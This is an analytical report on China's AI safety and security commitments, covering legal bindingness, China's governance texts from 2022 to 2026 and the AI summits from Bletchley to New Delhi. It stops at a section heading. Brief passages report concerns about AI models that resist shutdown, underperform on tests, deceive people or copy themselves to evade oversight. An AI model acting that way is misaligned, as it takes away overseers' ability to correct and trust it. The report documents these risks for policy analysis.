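# China's international commitments on AI safety and security, and how far they bind

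## What makes an international commitment binding, and how China talks about AI safety

China's international commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are the statements, declarations, resolutions and agreements in which its government has told other states how AI should develop and who should make the rules. The best known is the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping announced in Beijing in October 2023. China has also joined declarations at AI summits, supported United Nations (UN) resolutions, taken part in talks on autonomous weapons and exchanged promises with the United States.

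The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes AI governance as "a common task faced by all countries in the world" and calls for a shared framework and common standards. It places no legal duty on anyone, including China. Eleven months later, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), opened for signature the first legally binding treaty on AI, which China has not signed. Most of what China has endorsed is closer to the non-binding Initiative than to that treaty. The clearest exception is the agreement of 16 July 2026 that set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

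China's declared support for AI rules goes further than the duties it has accepted. The same is also true of the United States, which signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it, and so has no duty to carry it out. Comparing such cases fairly requires knowing the legal effect of each kind of text, how precise it is, and who checks compliance.

### From statement to treaty

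A commitment is legally binding when it creates a duty under international law, normally through a treaty that a state has signed and ratified. A political commitment is a public promise that creates no such duty. A government that breaks one may damage its reputation, but other states cannot bring a legal claim.

A document is legally binding if the parties meant it to be, whatever its title, as *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains. Sometimes the parties state their intention. Otherwise lawyers look at the wording, the form and the negotiating history, and they presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Governments that don't want to be legally bound therefore take care to make that clear. For example, the 35 states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of promises on security and human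 rights in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

The weakest form is the unilateral statement, in which one government sets out its own position, such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. China's ambassador to the UN sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General in a letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023), which gave it a UN document number and a wider readership but no more legal force. The International Court of Justice held in 1974, in a dispute over French nuclear tests, that a state can bind itself by a public declaration alone, but only if it intends to. The Initiative mostly sets out what "all countries should" do, which suggests little intent to bind China.

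Governments agree on the wording of a summit declaration at a conference that has no power to make law. The UN General Assembly also has no formal legislative power over states' conduct, even where its resolutions read like statutes. A joint statement by two leaders is usually political too, but its wording needs a closer reading because leaders can make a binding agreement in that form if they intend to.

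Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding texts can still shape what states expect of each other, and sometimes help customary law or a more binding agreement develop later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was openly aspirational, and a binding covenant on civil and political rights later took up its content. Abbott and colleagues take no position on whether this kind of development is likely in general, and it would be rash to assume it will happen for AI.

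A treaty that requires ratification binds a state in stages. A signature shows that the state is willing to continue the process, but it is not yet consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The signatory must still act in good faith not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state formally consents by ratifying the treaty, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Even then, the state does not have to carry out the treaty until it enters into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications.

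### Three scales, and a treaty to try them on

A treaty can be legally binding yet so vague that nobody could break it, so Abbott and colleagues judge commitments on three scales rather than simply as binding or not binding. Obligation is the degree to which a rule binds in law. It ranges from an unconditional duty, through escape clauses and mere exhortation, to an express statement that the parties do not intend to be bound. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies the conduct it requires; at the bottom of the scale, nobody can determine whether a state complies. Delegation is the authority that states give third parties, such as courts or monitoring bodies, to interpret and apply the rule.

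The scales vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but imposed no legal obligation, while the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere was binding and precise but gave almost no authority to anyone outside the parties. None of the scales measures whether states comply. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave compliance out of the definition so that researchers can ask whether law improves it.

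The Council of Europe's AI treaty, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is a good test case for the scales. The treaty covers the use of AI by public authorities and, more loosely, by private companies.

On obligation it scores high. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 uses the language of duty throughout ("Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures"), but Article 3 takes a good deal out of its reach:

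- A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and its democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use falls outside, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- National defence falls outside altogether.

The national security clause in the Council of Europe's AI convention keeps a condition, though no outside body can rule on whether a party has met it. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) treats the clause as a blanket exemption, but that description fits the defence clause better.

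The duties in the Council of Europe's AI convention are deliberately imprecise. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this to a 2020 feasibility study, which argued that detailed duties might be premature, that states would join a looser text more readily, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. She also finds that negotiators weakened protection during the drafting, especially by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. Each party may either apply the treaty's principles to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

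Experts disagree about how much this looseness weakens the obligations. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, quoted in SecurityWeek, considers them so broad and so full of caveats that they raise serious doubts about enforcement. Stoyanova argues that an abstract duty need not be a weaker one. She is right that a general duty is still a duty, and human rights courts may in time define what it requires. Until they do, Fanucci's worry seems more practical, because where institutions are weak, the states governed by a vague rule are mostly the ones who interpret it.

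Delegation is also low under the Council of Europe (2024) treaty, which no international court or inspectorate enforces. A Conference of the Parties may recommend interpretations. Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and appoints its own body to oversee compliance. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice.

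| Scale | Council of Europe Convention | Typical summit declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | High for parties once in force, with exemptions for security, defence and most research | None in law |
| Precision | Low: general principles, with wide choice of means | Usually low: shared concerns and aims |
| Delegation | Low: reports and recommendations | None, or a plan to meet again |

The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer combines high obligation with low precision and low delegation. It mostly urged states to act, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added exact and binding rules. Summit declarations belong near the bottom of the ranking, where Abbott and colleagues place the Group of Seven.

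The Convention is not yet in force, so all of this describes how it would operate. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, and the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed the same 21 on 23 October. They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The Convention can enter into force no sooner than three months after five parties have ratified, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Four more parties must therefore ratify, and at least three of them must be member states, because the EU is not one.

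China does not appear in the register. Two Chinese scholars, Li and Li (2024), in *Can't leave China out of AI*, present its absence from Western-led texts as a decision to keep its distance from West-centred rule-making. (They also write that 57 countries and regions signed the Convention in September 2024, but that is the number of states that negotiated it, and only ten parties signed.) This may well be Beijing's attitude, but the treaty's rules offer a simpler explanation. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the non-member states that helped draft the text may sign. There were eleven of these non-members, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, and China was not one of them. It could join only after the treaty enters into force, and only if invited with the unanimous consent of the parties. An invitation looks unlikely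 because the treaty's preamble opposes "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". China's absence is therefore weak evidence that it avoids binding rules as such.

### One word for safety and security

English-language debates usually separate AI safety, which concerns accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, from AI security, which concerns attackers and threats to the state. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全). The Chinese text of the Initiative (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, 2023) uses it for the security of states in their dealings with each other, for the security of society, and for a technical quality of AI systems, which it lists alongside reliability, controllability and fairness.

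In AI policy, *anquan* covers at least four concerns: control of the content a system may produce, protection against hacking, loss of human control over a system, and national security. A government can act on any one of these and truthfully report work on AI *anquan*. A promise that uses the word without explaining it is therefore less precise than its English translation suggests.

Analysts disagree about which meaning dominates. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues that Chinese policy documents have begun to use the term for the concerns of the international AI safety community, including existential risk. His colleague Scott Singer sees a strong similarity between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, thinks this convergence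 is partly imagined. He mainly cites a standard from China's cyberspace regulator that lists 31 safety and security risks, with violations of "core socialist values", including harm to national unity and social stability, at the top.

Colville's evidence is a good guide to what *anquan* means to the regulator and to companies that need its approval before they release a model. It does not show what the science ministry or the armed forces mean by the word. He also accepts that some of the 31 risks match international ones. Chinese officials can worry about losing control of AI and still rank political control first, so a foreign negotiator who hears *anquan* has to ask which concern is under discussion.

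### Who speaks for China

The foreign ministry speaks for China at the UN and in arms control talks. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, also speaks internationally. It released the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a notice from an association of privacy professionals. Two weeks later Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, suggested ways to put the Initiative into practice. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, he proposed using it to guide technical standards, building it into international exchanges, organising research on it and promoting it. These steps would spread the Initiative but would not make it more binding.

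The Ministry of Science and Technology sent a vice-minister to the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology deals with industry and its standards. The defence ministry and the People's Liberation Army are involved in military matters.

Whether a statement can bind a state depends partly on who makes it. In treaty law, a president, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state by virtue of office, while other officials generally need express authority. Implementation is a separate difficulty, because the armed forces have to exercise any restraint in military AI that a diplomat promises.

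### Four formulas that recur

Chinese texts on AI repeat certain phrases, whatever the forum. Abbott and colleagues report that the US State Department treats vague commitments without criteria for performance as a frequent sign that the parties did not intend to be legally bound. By that test, none of these phrases creates a legal duty, but some would require more of China than others if it followed them literally.

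China's support for a central UN role is mainly a preference about venue. The Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance of July 2024, which Li and Li cite, supports the UN as the primary platform and calls for more representation of developing countries. China has a veto in the Security Council, and the General Assembly cannot legislate. A government could support a central role for the UN and still oppose every binding text proposed there.

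China's statements on AI safety are most specific about sovereignty. According to the Chinese text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, those who supply AI products and services to another country should respect its sovereignty, obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction. The same clause opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs. In principle, an observer could check whether Chinese firms and agencies comply. But much of the clause repeats what local law already requires of foreign suppliers, and the language of non-interference also gives Beijing grounds to refuse outside scrutiny of its own systems.

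The equal right to develop AI would mainly constrain countries other than China. The Initiative states that every country has this right regardless of its "size, strength or social system", in the English text IAPP quotes, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development. States that restrict exports of AI technology would have to change the most. China would have to refrain from similar obstruction, but the text does not oblige it to share any particular model, chip or dataset.

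Human control, the requirement that people, not software, make a decision or be able to stop it, is the formula closest to AI safety in the English sense, and it could constrain China the most. The Initiative calls for AI technology to become more controllable and for all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, but it gives no test for either. A promise of human control begins to constrain a government when it specifies a decision that must be left to a person, such as choosing a target or launching a nuclear weapon, and the Initiative does not specify any.

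## China's own proposals for AI governance since 2022

The Chinese government has set out its views on AI governance in five main texts: a position paper on ethics (November 2022), the Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023), the Shanghai Declaration (July 2024), the Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) and a white paper on global governance (June 2026). None of them creates a duty in international law. They differ in what China asks for, whom it asks, and how much it says about its own conduct.

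*Artificial Intelligence Issues*, a list kept by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the first four, along with a 2024 plan on training and technical help for developing countries and a 2025 "AI+" initiative on international cooperation. The ministry files the list under its arms control department.

### Who speaks, and to whom

Of China's proposals since 2022, the Chinese government's *Position Paper on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) gives governments the most to do. China submitted it to a meeting of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons (Wang 2022, *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence*). It followed a 2021 paper on military AI. Four sentences in the 2022 paper begin "Governments should require R&D entities". Developers would have to avoid premature use of technologies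 with potentially serious consequences and keep AI under human control at all times. But under the paper, governments would also "require" developers to strengthen self-discipline and to build ethics into their work "voluntarily", which would leave a regulator little to enforce.

The Global AI Governance Initiative mostly replaces "governments" with "we". In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the "we" who "would like to suggest" the 11 proposals is plainly the Chinese government, but the "we" in the proposals could be every country. The ministry's Chinese text often has no subject. Its first proposal literally reads "developing AI should uphold" a people-centred approach. Chinese often omits subjects, so this need not be evasion, but the "we" in the English makes it sound more like a joint promise than the Chinese does.

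The English version also leaves out one demand in the Chinese clause on sovereignty, that foreign suppliers of AI accept the local courts' jurisdiction.

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) names no parties, although it uses the language of a summit agreement, such as "We agree", "We resolve" and "We decide to jointly combat" the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. Its last paragraph looks forward to "positive responses from governments", which suggests that governments are its audience rather than its authors. The city released it during the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, describes the Declaration as extending and implementing the Initiative's principles.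 It does extend them, to jobs and public literacy for example, but calling it an implementation is hard to justify because nobody has agreed to carry it out.

The same conference published the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) on the day Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the plan in full. Liu (2025), in *A new paradigm*, says that China and "global partners" initiated it jointly, though the text names no partners. Ministerial-level officials from more than 30 countries attended the conference, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), but attendance does not commit a government to the documents released there.

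Unlike the earlier documents, the State Council Information Office's white paper of 17 June 2026, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, makes China the subject of its sentences. Its main passage on AI is two paragraphs long and mostly describes what China has already done: it "has put forward" its Initiative, "has promoted" a UN resolution on capacity-building and "has held" workshops.

### A count of the clauses

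The count below sorts the sentences of the Initiative and the Action Plan to separate what China recommends from what it promises. It leaves out the preambles and treats each English sentence as one clause, classed by its first main verb. A sentence is a principle if it states a value or a right, or takes a position for or against something. It is a call if China asks a named group, or everybody, to act, and an undertaking only if China says what it will itself do.

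| Kind of clause | Initiative (2023) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and positions | 14 | 6 |
| Calls on others or on everybody | 12 | 30 |
| Undertakings by China | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 36 |
| Clauses with a deadline or an amount | 0 | 0 |

The Initiative uses "we should" in 15 of its 26 clauses and "we oppose" in four. The rest include "we must", "we call for", "we support" and "R&D entities should". The Action Plan uses "we need to" in 26 of its 36 clauses and "we encourage" in another four. Neither document contains the word "will". The Shanghai Declaration uses "will" often but does not specify who "we" are.

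Some of these classifications are debatable. The Initiative's appeal for prudence in military AI counts here as a call because it names who should act, but prudence is an attitude, which is closer to a principle. Reclassifying such cases would change the first two rows but not the third. The closest thing to an undertaking is "We support discussions" at the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which signals China's position to other governments but doesn't commit it to any step.

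The "we" in the text includes China, so its calls for collective action can also be read as promises by China, and others could quote them if Beijing ignored its own advice. But the text doesn't specify what each country should do, so they would have little to measure China's conduct against.

Between 2023 and 2025, China's proposals moved from principles towards calls for action. The 2025 Action Plan asks for more things that could be built than the 2023 Initiative did, such as a unified standard for computing power, cross-border open-source communities and platforms on which countries recognise each other's safety assessments. Liang, in *Solidarity, inclusiveness and a future for all*, a column for the state news agency Xinhua, presents this as a move from consensus to implementation. However, the plan still has no timetable, budget or list of who will do the work.

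In the white paper, the State Council Information Office gives specific figures on climate and biodiversity. It repeats China's pledges that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030 and that its net greenhouse gas emissions will fall to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. It also puts China's investment in a biodiversity fund at 1.5 billion yuan, and the fund's reach at 31 projects in 45 countries. The AI passage has no comparable target or sum. Climate and biodiversity have had treaties and regular conferences for decades, with reporting rules that push governments to give figures. AI has none of this yet, so nothing outside China was pressing it to be specific, which may explain the difference.

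### Risk-level testing, followed through the texts

The Initiative's fifth proposal, one of its most concrete on safety, says that "we should promote the establishment" of a system for testing and assessing AI according to its level of risk. In principle this could become a serious rule, with regulators sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do and developers having to test the dangerous ones more strictly before release.

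The proposal's wording requires very little. The only actor it names is "we", and the task is to promote the establishment of a testing system, which is less than establishing one and much less than testing a particular model. A government could claim to have complied by holding a seminar on testing. The proposal does not define risk levels, list the dangers to test for, specify what should happen to a model that fails, or set a date.

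People outside the country also could not tell if it had done nothing, because the Initiative does not require reports and has no body that receives test results. Even the Council of Europe's loosely worded AI convention would require regular reports. A stricter version of the Chinese proposal might require companies to test their most capable models for specified dangers before release and send the results to a named authority.

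Later texts are firmer in some ways and weaker in others. The Shanghai Declaration is clearer about who should act, but its verb is weaker: "We encourage countries, in light of their national conditions" to set up testing by risk level. The qualifier allows a government to decide that its conditions call for very little. The Action Plan uses a stronger verb, "build", for its "risk testing and evaluation system", and adds that countries should share information on AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. But it returns to the less specific "we" as the actor, and it only proposes to "explore" how to manage systems by category and tier.

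The Action Plan's most useful addition is the idea of "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". A government would normally want to know how another country's assessment was done before accepting it, so such a platform could let China and other countries see how each other's tests are done. The plan lists the idea among ways leading AI countries might help developing ones, and leaves the details open. The white paper's passages on AI do not mention testing.

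### Loss of control and misuse

The treatment of severe risks has changed since 2023, but not in one direction. The table follows two of them through the five texts.

| Text | Human control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2022 | Governments should require developers to keep AI under human control | Governments should prohibit uses that break laws, ethics or standards |
| Initiative, 2023 | Developers should keep AI under human control | Joint action against use by terrorists, extremists and organised crime |
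| Shanghai Declaration, 2024 | "Human decision-making and supervision" as the basis for managing risk | The same groups, with hacking and malware added |
| Action Plan, 2025 | "Controllability" as a general aim | Explore ways to trace AI services |
| White paper, 2026 | Weapon systems should stay under human control | Misuse named as a source of new security risks |

The wording on human control became less demanding over these years. The 2022 paper asked governments to impose a duty on developers, and the Initiative kept the duty but dropped the government's role in imposing it. The Action Plan has no equivalent clause, and the later white paper calls for human control only over weapons. The Initiative also omits the 2022 paper's advice that governments should "bear in mind worst-case scenarios".

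The language on misuse became more technical. The Action Plan no longer lists terrorists and criminals. It covers traceability and emergency response instead, which are more useful to a regulator. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), a later document from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warns that AI is lowering the threshold for cyberattacks and conflict between states. The Initiative, the Declaration and the Action Plan never mention AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons, one of the misuse risks that most concerns safety researchers.

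China's strongest language about losing control of AI comes from speeches. In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that AI must always be under human control. His speech made human control a general principle again, after the white paper had applied it only to weapons a month earlier.

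In September 2026 TC260, a Chinese national standards committee for cybersecurity, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, including recursive self-improvement (systems improving themselves), and raises the question of whether the technology could advance beyond human control. It also covers industry reports of models that resist being shut down and underperform on tests. These concerns are much closer to those of Western safety researchers than anything in the five diplomatic texts. However, the framework is a domestic document, and China has not turned it into a proposal to other states.

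### The case for taking the statements seriously

Both speeches and the TC260 passage appear in the main favourable collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. This memo is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction and wants governments to coordinate to prevent it. MIRI published the memo in July 2026 and updated it in October. *Promising Signals* claims that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on AI governance since at least 2017.

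MIRI's memo quotes both the Initiative and the Action Plan accurately, but the first quotation is selective. It joins the Initiative's tenth proposal, on using technology to govern AI, to the final sentence, on an international institution. The ellipsis between them omits two sentences in which China calls for developing countries to have more say and for help in closing the gap in AI. Readers of the memo therefore see China's support for an institution without the demands that accompany it. The phrase from the Action Plan, "a widely recognized safety governance framework", comes from the plan's only point on safety, which accounts for six of its 36 clauses.

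The July version of the MIRI memo introduced Xi's words as a warning that AI "could escape human control". The October version keeps the quotation without that description, which is fairer, because Xi spoke of measures to prevent a loss of control and, in the quoted passage, did not say how likely that was.

Of the 13 entries in the October version, eight quote or describe Chinese officials, state bodies or joint declarations that China supported. The other five concern academics and China's AI safety institute, and every explicit mention of extinction or existential risk is in those five. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, told the Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Scholars of his standing may well influence policy, and Beijing evidently lets them say such things abroad, but their statements do not commit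 the government.

The official quotations show that senior Chinese leaders regard loss of control as a legitimate subject for international talks, which is useful to a foreign government deciding whether to propose them. The quotations contain almost nothing about what China would accept in return. The main exception is Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. In the official statements in the memo, China neither offers inspection nor accepts a limit on how capable its models may become. MIRI claims that China is willing to talk, and its evidence supports that claim.

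### Influence, or a first step towards rules?

*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, argues that Beijing uses these texts to look like a responsible leader while it catches up in AI and exports its own norms, especially to developing countries. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who thinks China promotes openness because it still needs foreign models, chips, talent and research.

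The best evidence for this reading is that China attached an amount and a date to a promise about training. In his July 2026 speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, along with cooperation centres for six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. An action plan that Chinese government departments issued the same day covers eight areas of cooperation. The ones named in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) are data, computing power, open-source development, applications and digital talent.

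Some Chinese analysts see the same change of emphasis and approve of it. A report from Fudan University says that managing security risks remains a minimum requirement, but governance will increasingly have to address how to make AI accessible and affordable to more countries.

The offer is small for a campaign to buy influence. Five thousand training places come to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world, while the white paper reports that China has trained 80,000 people under its broader Global Development Initiative. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes China as balancing its ambitions against financial restraint. The offer can still appeal to a country with few chips and few AI engineers, which may reasonably care more about training than about rules for frontier models. Capital Ethiopia (2026) interprets the white paper as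 a bid to be seen as contributing to the existing order rather than challenging it, and suggests that broad backing gives China room to argue that its vision is more than rhetoric.

China can seek influence and still mean what it says. The more serious reply to the critics is that principles normally come before rules, so vague texts are to be expected at this stage. China's domestic rules offer some support for this. The 2022 paper and the Initiative both called for ethical review of AI research, and in April 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on such review. B2fxxx's blog post *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026) reproduces the measures in machine translation.

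The international texts give less support to the idea that China's proposals are leading towards rules. If they were, one would expect the texts to become clearer about who should act and to use firmer verbs over time. Instead, "Governments should require" in 2022 became "R&D entities should" in 2023 and "We encourage countries" in 2024. The Action Plan uses a firmer verb, "build", but omits the clause on human control. The 2022 paper called for "international agreement" on AI ethics (though this may have meant no more than consensus), while the later texts refer to frameworks and standards. China has also been reusing its principles as well as developing them. In November 2025, two years after Xi announced the Initiative, the Chinese government sent it to a UN panel as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025).

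China proposes treaties when it wants them. With Russia, it put forward a draft treaty against weapons in outer space in 2008 and a revised text in 2014, although The Strategist points out that few other states took it up. None of the five AI texts contains anything like a draft treaty on safety. The critics are therefore right about where China has been most specific so far. The reply is that rules will follow, but outside China that is still a prediction.

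## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The international AI summits are a better guide to what China will agree to than its own proposals, because at the summits its government has had to accept or decline wording that it did not control. The four summits so far were at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), in Seoul (May 2024), in Paris (February 2025) and in New Delhi (February 2026). Governments endorsed seven texts at these summits, all political commitments. China endorsed three of them, while the United States and the United Kingdom each endorsed six.

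| Text | Date | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing | November 2023 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (annex to the Declaration) | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
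| Paris statement | February 2025 | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The most detailed promises about testing AI models are all in texts that China did not endorse.

### Bletchley Park: shared risks, separate testing

The UK called the first summit to discuss "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced at the time. China, the United States, the UK, 25 other countries and the EU agreed to its main text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit (UK Government, 2023)*. New Zealand joined it in October 2024.

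In the Declaration, the governments accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do not do what people meant them to do. Cybersecurity and biotechnology worried the governments most. Beijing's own Initiative, issued two weeks earlier, does not mention biological weapons, so on biotechnology Beijing accepted a blunter description of the dangers than it had offered itself.

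The governments were much less definite about what they would do. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". They would build a shared scientific understanding, support an inclusive research network and develop their own risk-based policies, which could include tools for safety testing. But they recognised that approaches might differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a qualifier much like the one in the Shanghai Declaration eight months later. It is hard to see how a signatory could break these promises. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

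On the second day, a smaller group of leaders representing ten countries and the EU went further and, along with ten companies, backed *Safety Testing* (UK Government, 2023). The governments recognised a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test the frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release. The tests would look for risks to national security and public safety, and governments planned to share the results where they safely could.

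Neither China nor any Chinese company was in the group. The statement gives no reason, but it refers to work with "other governments with aligned interests", which suggests a meeting of close partners. Eighteen of the 28 countries that agreed to the Declaration were outside the group, including India and Brazil. China's absence is therefore poor evidence that it rejected testing.

*Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023) also lists bolder ideas, without naming who raised them. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Another suggestion was to presume certain models dangerous until their developers prove otherwise. Participants agreed to return to these ideas at later summits, but neither appears in the texts from Seoul, Paris or New Delhi.

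### Seoul: three texts without China

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second summit. It had three outcome documents, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024): a leaders' declaration, an annex to it and a statement by ministers. (Sixteen companies, some of them outside the West, made separate pledges.)

The leaders' group was the same ten countries and the EU that had backed the Bletchley testing statement. Their *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK Government, 2024) calls for cooperation to promote "democratic values" and supports a code of conduct from the Group of Seven, to which China does not belong. In the annex, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK Government, 2024), the leaders say they aim to build a network of AI safety institutes,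 the public bodies that study and test advanced models.

China's absence from the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), which ministers agreed the next day, is more informative. The statement is more precise about severe risks than the other six texts. The ministers recognised that a model could pose such a risk if it gave non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a risk would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

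Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed, including India, Indonesia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so the group now extended beyond a small circle of Western partners. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK Government), the co-host's press release, reports that Chinese officials attended in person and that China engaged in that day's discussions on safety. China's decision not to sign therefore looks more deliberate than its absence from the leaders' texts, although the release does not explain it. This inference needs some caution, because Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and did not sign in Seoul (the EU's signature partly covers Ireland).

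China had agreed that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe, but it did not join the first attempt to define when a model becomes too dangerous. The countries that did join committed to little. Their ministers "recognised" roles and "planned" to collaborate, and no signatory had to apply a threshold to a company.

### Paris and New Delhi: safety recedes

France and India co-chaired the third summit and gave it a wider agenda. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and development. Only one of its six numbered paragraphs is about trust and safety. In it, the signatories commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there and promise to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". They do not mention catastrophic harm, biological misuse or loss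 of control, and they do not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

China and nearly 60 other states signed. The French presidency's list of signatories, released that day, also includes Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Sciences Po, a Paris university, so the text was clearly not a treaty. The signatories also looked forward to China's World AI Conference that summer. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster.

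The United States and the UK refused to sign. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, quickly made use of the American refusal, citing analysts who thought it gave China's Global AI Governance Initiative "greater relevance". But whether a country signed is weak evidence of how much it cared about dangerous AI, because the statement contained so little about safety. For example, the UK refused even though it had hosted the first summit, co-hosted the second and set up an institute to test frontier models. American policy had changed more clearly. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the new administration emphasised opportunity over safety.

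A year later all three governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It had the support of 88 countries and international organisations by 21 February 2026, and three more countries had joined by 24 February, according to *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Russia also endorsed it.

The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) adopted does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, industry-led measures and policies that enable innovation. The endorsers also "recognize" a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, which countries may adapt or ignore. The move from safety to security is noticeable in English, but the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so a Chinese official could still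 describe the declaration as one on AI *anquan*.

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". No earlier summit had produced binding commitments either. The New Delhi Declaration omitted Bletchley's description of the danger and Seoul's attempt to make it more exact. China, the United States and the UK again endorsed the same text, but it set lower expectations for them on safety than any of the earlier ones.

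### The International AI Safety Report

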